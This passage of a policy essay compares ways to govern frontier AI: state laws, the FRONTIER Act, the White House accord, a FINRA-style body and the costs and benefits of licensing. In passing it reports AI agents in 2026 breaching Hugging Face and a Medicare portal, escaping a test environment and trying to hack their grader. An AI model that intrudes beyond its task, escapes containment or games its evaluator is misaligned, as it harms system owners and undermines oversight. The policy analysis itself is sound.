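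The Ostroms' evidence has an important limit when applied to frontier AI. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can see when someone takes too much water, suffer the consequences themselves, and can usually recover from a bad season. A frontier developer's mistakes may be invisible to outsiders and mostly harm strangers. Elinor Ostrom recognised similar difficulties when she applied her ideas to global warming in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), listing leakage, inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming and free riding among the problems that many small efforts could create.

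### Iteration is a separate choice

Iterative governance concerns how often rules change and polycentric governance concerns who makes them, so a system can have one without the other. A single regulator can iterate. After an air accident, for example, the FAA can order changes to every American aircraft of the same type. Conversely, fifty states could each pass an AI law and leave it unchanged for ten years.

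To revise a rule well, a government needs to hear about failures and make someone responsible for acting on them. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can update them, so the annual review might not lead to any change. A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators because the law expires unless they renew it. The first draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill discussed below, had such a clause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's transparency and audit duties would have lapsed after three years.

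### Thierer's programme of soft law

A month after the Senate hearing on licensing, Thierer (2023) set out a programme for decentralised governance in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that a global regulator was unwise and unlikely to work. He favoured "permissionless innovation" as the default, meaning a general freedom to develop AI without approval, but accepted that a few uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police, might need stricter rules.

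Thierer would rely heavily on soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements that courts cannot enforce. Professional associations and standards bodies would write technical and ethical norms, and AI developers would share what they know about new risks. Where a global agreement could not be reached, small groups of states could make their own, as the signatories of the Paris Call have since done. In related work, he also relied on the courts and on agencies' existing powers. He expected all of this to be improvised, with "adhocracy" replacing bureaucracy.

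Thierer's main model is the internet, whose engineers publish technical standards that nobody has to adopt. But a network that ignores those standards can't exchange data with others, so its owner has a selfish reason to follow them. AI safety norms often lack this incentive, because a model with weak safeguards still works and may be cheaper to build. Most of the bodies in his programme are advisers by the Ostroms' test, and only the courts and agencies are centres of authority. Courts work best when an injured person can identify who caused the harm and that party can afford to pay, conditions that may not hold in a very large disaster.

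### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, would give the private bodies more power. She made two complementary proposals in 2023. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, written with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed that developers register large models with the government and tell it in confidence how they had trained them and what the models could do. Registration would give officials the information they need to decide what to regulate, without requiring anyone to judge a model safe.

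*Regulatory Markets*, which Hadfield wrote with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can revoke their licences. This differs from self-regulation because every company must have a regulator, even though it can switch to another.

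Competition is supposed to make private regulators keep improving their methods. A legislature may take years to replace a bad safety test, but a private regulator that finds a better one can start using it the next day and win customers. But companies may prefer a lenient regulator to a skilful one, so the government still needs enough expertise to tell them apart.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

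*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations. Most frontier proposals use a compute threshold to identify dangerous models. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the veto in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it has more time to work on them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

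The threshold counts only the computation used to train a model, but a developer can also improve results by using more computation when the model runs. Even training compute is hard to define. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and training runs may fail and restart, so a regulator must decide whether to count that computation. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that takes too few operations to train to be covered. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

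Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing regulation on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power. Regulators could then examine matters that no model test would reveal, such as how the company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by an employee. They think the most urgent purpose of regulation is to help the public and officials find out how large the risks are.

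An entity-based rule can be light or strict, and a government could use one to license developers, so the proposal does not settle whether developers should need prior approval. Such a rule suits iterative governance better than a compute threshold, because officials who already supervise a company can examine any new technique it adopts. But a company that spends too little to be covered could still copy much of a leading model's ability through distillation.

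### What Cihon, Maas and Kemp found

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, also considered whether AI needs one international body or several. They looked at how other international regimes had fared, including those for trade, the environment and arms control. They found that a central body has more political influence over governments and is more efficient, because governments don't have to attend many overlapping forums. But central bodies can be slow and brittle, and it is difficult to get many states to join one with strict rules. The Bridgetown summit had the same difficulty in 2026, when a broad invitation produced only a call to begin discussions.

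Cihon, Maas and Kemp found that other considerations depended on how governments designed the body. A good central institution could stop states from shopping for the most convenient forum, but such shopping sometimes helps reformers get round a blocked forum. Separate institutions can also organise themselves. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether it was becoming organised or was simply inadequate. Their comparison of historical cases doesn't establish how much weight each factor deserves for AI, but we can now apply their test to American law.

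### The state laws

California's SB 53 came a year after the veto of SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

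Federal legislators then borrowed from the states. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the reporting duties in the June 2026 draft of the federal bill to California's and New York's. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a similar reading by the law firm DLA Piper, which also sees the influence of Illinois.

This looks like the mutual adjustment the Ostroms described, since each legislature started from the previous one's text and several made it stricter. But they copied the laws before anyone could know whether they worked. California's had been in force for five months when the federal draft came out, and New York's had not taken effect. So far the legislatures have learned from one another what can pass, but they have little evidence about how to prevent harm.

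The states also planned for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that provisions in the state rules could spare companies duplicate work if Congress or a federal agency adopts comparable requirements.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It combines ideas from Hadfield with an entity-based rule. The bill would license independent verification organisations to examine developers, but developers would not need a licence to release a model.

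A developer's duties depend on its size. Large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the top tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, earns $6 billion and has spent $12 billion. It must hire a verifier to judge whether its framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, which is harder than judging whether the company keeps its promises. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the verifier decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk,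 it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that such an order could also cover use inside the company. State attorneys general could choose to receive the developer's reports and help enforce the reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) still defines a frontier model by a compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. That answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about what to count, but a highly capable model could fall below the threshold.

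Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. But it also wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI takes this objection further, arguing that the July bill lets a company decide for itself whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the dangers.

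I would expect the middle cases to matter most in practice.

A verifier might find Heron's safeguards inadequate without thinking disaster is close, and the July bill gives the government no clear power to stop the model in that case.

The sponsors changed their treatment of state laws twice in less than six months.

| Version | Effect on state laws | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft of 4 June | States could not regulate how developers build models | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
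| Bill of 23 July | States could not add new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Permanent |
| Revision of 19 November | States could go further than the federal rules | Permanent federal minimum |

ARI pointed out that the July version would ban new state rules immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision turned the ban into a minimum standard. States therefore remain independent centres that can respond if the federal rules prove too weak. As Hashim and colleagues note, the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

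### The White House accord and a FINRA for AI

President Trump preferred voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and assign an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

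The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the signatories already had all four layers. The companies made their promises somewhat firmer at a meeting on 3 December. CNA reported that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. This is still self-regulation, because the accord imposes no legal consequence on a company that misses the deadline.

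The industry's own proposal goes further. On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI companies would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

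At that stage the body would issue deployment licences. Private funding would not make the system polycentric, because a single organisation would control access to the American market. Amodei wanted a federal agency to have this power instead.

FINRA's independence is also limited because the SEC has to approve the rules it drafts, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). According to the article, AI companies would need a law even for a body they set up themselves, partly to avoid accusations of running a cartel. American courts also limit how much government power Congress can hand to a private body, a constitutional problem that Kevin Frazier examines in a paper listed in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court held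 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would likely need similar government review.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. It recommends that only funders outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe, though companies could help fund shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, also draws on finance and concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

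### What governments learned from the agent incidents

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 test how well this system learns. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face within days. In the statement introducing the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited an escape from a developer's test environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same day.

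The speed is a little misleading, because the FRONTIER Act's main ideas were already in the June draft. A clearer response came on 9 September, when Gottheimer and Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find, track and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The White House accord also included a promise to stop models from hacking other systems. But Congress had not enacted any of the frontier bills by early December. Saxena quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow" in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

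The other intrusion went much worse. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, so it could not revise its rules in response until then. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

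California's reporting law was already in force, but it probably would not have helped. It defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real, so a minor breach of a health portal does not clearly qualify. Reports also go to California officials, and the law does not require them to warn a foreign government. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it is of little use if the company isn't watching its agents closely.

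A simple amendment would close part of this gap by requiring developers to notify the owner of any outside system that their model enters without permission, however small the damage. California's yearly review of definitions does not cover the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to make this change itself.

Several centres acted where others held back. Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax, but the Federal Trade Commission investigated how OpenAI and Anthropic had contained and disclosed the incidents, and Australia began planning its own rules. Either a central or a polycentric system could provide inspectors inside OpenAI, who might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings are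 a good argument for protecting whistleblowers and giving verifiers access to internal records.

### Auditor shopping, uneven duties and gaps

If developers choose their own auditors, they can look for the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence would discourage this, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the verifier market every year. But only a handful of companies would qualify for the top tier. A verifier with one such client might depend on it for most of its income, which would give the verifier a strong reason to avoid a damaging finding.

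Having the government assign verifiers to developers would help. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, though Congress replaced it with a study. Assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Fathom rely on, since a better verifier could no longer win clients directly. The government could preserve some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose past assessments proved accurate. Assignment seems justified despite the lost competition, because developers who choose their own verifiers may not reward accuracy anyway.

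Uneven duties are a smaller problem for frontier developers than the industry suggests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, covering every kind of use. Only three states have the frontier laws discussed here, and a large company can meet the strictest deadline everywhere. The burden would grow if many more states passed conflicting rules, which is a reason to standardise forms and definitions while letting states set stricter duties.

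The FRONTIER Act's top tier requires high revenue as well as high spending, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would escape it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would catch that laboratory, and Congress could easily adopt the test. Foreign developers are harder to cover. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit their models. The United States could block a Chinese company's online service from its market, but that would not keep out the company's open weights.

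## The argument that some harms cannot be corrected

Iterative governance works when a society survives its mistakes and can learn from them. Australia could start planning new rules after the Medicare breach because the breach had done little damage. The main argument for prior approval is that a frontier model might one day do so much damage that nobody gets a second attempt. It has five steps:

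1. Governments can learn from mistakes only if society survives them and can repair most of the damage.
2. Some frontier models could do damage that nobody can repair.
3. Their developers could not pay for that damage afterwards, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent it.
4. An examiner could detect enough of the danger in advance.
5. Developers should therefore need approval first.

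Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, because approval also has drawbacks. Whether its benefits outweigh them depends on numbers that the two camps estimate very differently.

### Tegmark's threshold

In November 2025 the podcaster Shapira hosted a debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that covered most of these steps. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. A month before the debate, the institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Ball, the former Trump adviser who later criticised the Fable order, opposed the ban.

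Tegmark soon described something closer to a licence. The law would list harms that society refuses to accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, without having to define superintelligence. A developer would have to convince independent experts that its model would not cause these harms. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

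Tegmark agreed with Ball that people had learned to live with fire and cars by trial and error, and he wanted to keep that approach for most AI, including self-driving cars and drug discovery tools. But he argued that technology eventually becomes so powerful that even one mistake is too many. No government would let shops sell hydrogen bombs and wait for a nuclear war before regulating them. He put superintelligence in the same class, because machines that outperformed people at everything, including AI research and building robots, would no longer need people and might not let them correct anything.

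The threshold is a persuasive idea, but Tegmark had less evidence that AI would cross it. He put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments never created a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. He cited a paper he had written with MIT students, in which they calculated that a popular method for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. The calculation covers only one method, and developers may find others or stop short of superintelligence.

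Ball replied that nobody had given a persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction. Every general-purpose technology helps to improve itself, he said, as when people use iron to make better iron, and none has escaped its makers' control. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of the process and had set its speed. AI has since taken over much of the work of building new models, though it cannot yet build a successor without people.

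### Bostrom's urn

Tegmark's threshold resembles an older idea. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

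He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. He then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could not keep this secret for long, because other physicists would work it out. It could not confiscate all the glass and metal either, so sooner or later someone would destroy a city.

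Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

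Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, frontier AI may not be a black ball.

If anyone could make a bomb from a battery and some glass, as in the thought experiment, licensing laboratories would achieve nothing. Bostrom thinks that general protection against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. A licence can help while a dangerous model is expensive to train, but it helps much less after the model's weights become public.

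### A developer that cannot pay

A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens if the disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Liability may therefore not remove the need for a licence. Economists call a developer in this position judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a theoretical model of accidents to work out how such a party would behave.

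Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. (Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams.) The expected damage, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $20 billion, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But the developer can lose only its $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. If removing the risk costs $5 billion, a developer that considers only its own money won't pay for it.

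How much insolvency weakens a company's incentive to take care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, and Shavell found that it takes too little care whenever the harm exceeds its assets. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. This gives it a stronger reason to be careful, and it takes too little care only if its assets are below a critical level that is lower than the harm. Insolvency therefore matters most where safety is expensive. If removing the risk cost $1 billion and the courts expected the developer to do it, the developer would spend the money to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion.

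Judgment-proof parties also take up risky activities too often. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers requiring them to have a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before they start. An asset requirement may shut out some parties whose activities are worthwhile, and insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are. Neither remedy suits a $20 trillion risk, because no AI developer owns that much and an insurer would have to judge a model with the same imperfect tests as a government examiner.

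The Common Dreams article concludes that Congress should license frontier developers, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. But a regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test before any disaster happens, while the company can still pay. The risk that a developer couldn't pay for a disaster is therefore a good argument for some binding rule in advance, but that rule could be a compulsory audit rather than a licence.

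Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as calling for regulation "in addition to" existing liability rules, and agrees with him.

### Ball's concession and his alternative

Ball conceded during the debate that liability fails for extreme risks. Tegmark had asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball added an example short of extinction: someone uses an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that costs $100 trillion. A lawsuit could bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the loss uncompensated. Ball accepted that such risks are a classic reason for governments to do more than wait for lawsuits, but he didn't want them to regulate the model.

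Ball preferred to control physical chokepoints. Someone who designs a virus with AI still has to obtain its genetic material, and the law can require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Ball had worked on such policies in the Trump administration. Bostrom, who takes extreme risks much more seriously than Ball does, similarly suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

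This is a strong reply for biological weapons. DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used, even if it was stolen, foreign or open-weight, so it covers cases a licence would miss. But neither a cyberattack nor a model that escapes its developer's control needs a laboratory. Ball mentioned cyberattacks too, but his examples of chokepoints were all biological.

Ball also thought the leading companies would not release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark replied that companies often don't know what their products will do, as with the drug thalidomide. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports Tegmark on this point, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face.

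Ball and Tegmark came closest to agreement on what a regulator should be allowed to consider. Ball feared that a regulator advised by unions and other interest groups would block a useful model because it might replace workers. He said he would not be particularly worried if the Supreme Court voted on each frontier model and had to decide only whether it was likely to take over the world, though he still wouldn't support such a law. Tegmark agreed that refusals over jobs were a real danger and said he would be happy to start by requiring only a quantitative case that the model would not overthrow the US government. A law with a short list of grounds for refusal would address much of Ball's concern, but not his separate objection that lawmakers would be writing the rules too early.

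### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, made a similar argument about timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

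In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

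Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access like that of its employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
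- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause to development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed limits on chip exports and measures against model theft, so that a slowdown wouldn't let China overtake the United States.

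Amodei forecast the botnet without giving a probability. Societies can recover from that kind of disaster, at least at the scale he describes. The forecast is better evidence that the damage from waiting for accidents is growing than that the next accident will be irreversible.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him, but others questioned his motives. Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it, and he thought demanding regulation as a condition would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to large companies seeking exemptions from competition rules and called them "a cartel by any other name". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said days earlier that AI laboratories were stressing security problems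 because they planned to sell security products.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a new law, as OpenAI had just done by pausing training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. But a company that pauses for much longer falls behind its rivals, which is the collective action problem that Schiff described. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The companies' motives are a good reason not to let them write the rules, but don't show that the warning is false.

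Other sceptics doubted that anyone could slow AI down. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who think they can control the speed are "just deluding themselves" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

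Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under his group's forecasting model, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

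### When approval is worth its cost

Approval is worth having if the damage it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of delays and mistaken refusals. In symbols, the condition is:

p × s × c × L > D + (1 − p) × f × B

The values below are invented to show how it works, and all of them refer to the same year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance of a catastrophic model, if nobody stops it | 0.1% |
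| s | Share of such models that examiners detect and block | 50% |
| c | Share of developers that the law covers | 60% |
| L | Loss from the catastrophe | $20 trillion |
| D | Cost of delay | $3 billion |
| f | Share of safe models that examiners wrongly refuse | 5% |
| B | Benefit that the safe models would bring | $20 billion |

Without approval, the expected loss is 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion. Examiners catch half of the danger among the 60% of developers they can reach, so approval prevents 30% of the loss, or $6 billion. Approval costs about $4 billion, with $3 billion from delay and about $1 billion from wrongful refusals, so it saves more than it costs. If the law covers only 30% of developers, the benefit falls to $3 billion, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is coverage of about 40%.

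Other changes can also reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Damage prevented | Cost | Does approval pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| c falls to 30% | $3 billion | $4 billion | No |
| p falls to 0.05% | $3 billion | $4 billion | No |
| p falls to 0.01% | $0.6 billion | $4 billion | No |
| B rises to $60 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | About even |
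| Examiners refuse every model | $12 billion | $23 billion | No |

The sharpest dispute is over p. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01% if governments added no further regulation, though Shapira rounded this up to 0.1% when summarising the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticised licensing in 2023, also reject Tegmark's picture of AI as a new species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Shapira thought the debaters' policies followed almost entirely from their estimates of p, but the table suggests that coverage also matters.

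Cheaper safeguards also affect p. The condition compares licensing with doing nothing, but a government could require audits and DNA screening instead. If those measures halved the chance of catastrophe to 0.05%, adding licensing would no longer be worthwhile in this example. Supporters of licensing need to show that it catches dangers that the cheaper measures miss.

The share that examiners detect is uncertain because tests of frontier models are unreliable. Lifland supports Amodei's call for a power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of assessing these risks is so weak. An examiner could make up for poor tests only up to a point by refusing every doubtful model. In the last row of the table, refusing everything stops every covered catastrophic model, but the losses it causes are almost twice those it prevents.

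Coverage can also be misleading, because the condition is based on the number of developers, which works only if they are all equally dangerous. If the careless ones are abroad or working in secret, a law might cover 60% of developers but only 30% of the risk.

People who oppose licensing usually expect higher values for D, f and B. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, the $20 billion estimate of the benefit is far too low. Tegmark would reply that most of the benefit comes from tools that developers can already control, and that an examiner would have little reason to refuse those tools.

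L would be much smaller for Amodei's botnet. If it caused $300 billion of damage and the other values stayed the same, approval would be worth its cost only if the chance of such an attack that year was above about 4%.

### If extinction has no price

The example's loss of $20 trillion is far too low for the event Ball and Tegmark were discussing. If everyone died, and each of 8 billion lives counted as a loss of $10 million, L would be $80,000 trillion. Even at Ball's probability of 0.01%, approval would then prevent an expected loss of $2.4 trillion at a cost of $4 billion. It would still be worth the cost if the chance of extinction were one in five million.

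A low estimate of p is therefore not enough to defeat the argument once L includes extinction. Ball would also need to show that examiners could hardly ever recognise such a model, or that approval would create comparable dangers. But the result should not reassure supporters of licensing too much, because it depends almost entirely on a probability as small as one in five million, which nobody can measure.

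Some people refuse to treat extinction as a finite loss. If L is infinite, approval is justified whatever finite losses it causes, as long as it has some chance of preventing extinction. The same reasoning justifies a total ban on AI research or Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, so an infinite L gives no way to tell a sensible precaution from an extreme one. It can also count against approval. Amodei thinks that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If examiners wrongly refused a model that would have prevented extinction, the loss would also be infinite.

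Even someone who puts survival above everything else should oppose approval if it raises the chance of catastrophe more than it lowers it. In the example, approval lowers that chance by p × s × c, or 0.03 percentage points. It might also raise the chance, perhaps by helping a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

Ball most feared tyranny, which he thought licensing would make substantially more likely. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that causes human extinction or permanently blights humanity's future, so a tyranny that never ended could be weighed alongside extinction.

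## The argument that early rules will be wrong

Ball's low estimate of the chance of catastrophe was only one of his reasons for opposing a licence. In the debate with Tegmark that Shapira hosted, he also argued that governments don't yet know enough to write good safety rules for general-purpose models, and would struggle to correct bad ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows which properties make a general-purpose model safe.
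2. An examiner needs a standard to apply, so lawmakers who require approval now would have to guess at one.
3. Companies, examiners and other groups come to depend on a binding standard, which makes a wrong guess hard to correct.
4. Governments should therefore let people use the technology first and base the rules on what they learn.

The first step is hard to dispute, but someone who doesn't know what makes a model safe also can't be sure that releasing it is safe. The conclusion follows only if society can withstand the harm from its mistakes and learns from them in time.

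Ball's move to OpenAI gives him a personal stake in the question. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he would lead a new team working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He was due to start on 6 July, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in avoiding delays, although a large developer can also gain from a licence that keeps out smaller rivals. Ball made these arguments seven months before the announcement.

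### What an examiner could approve

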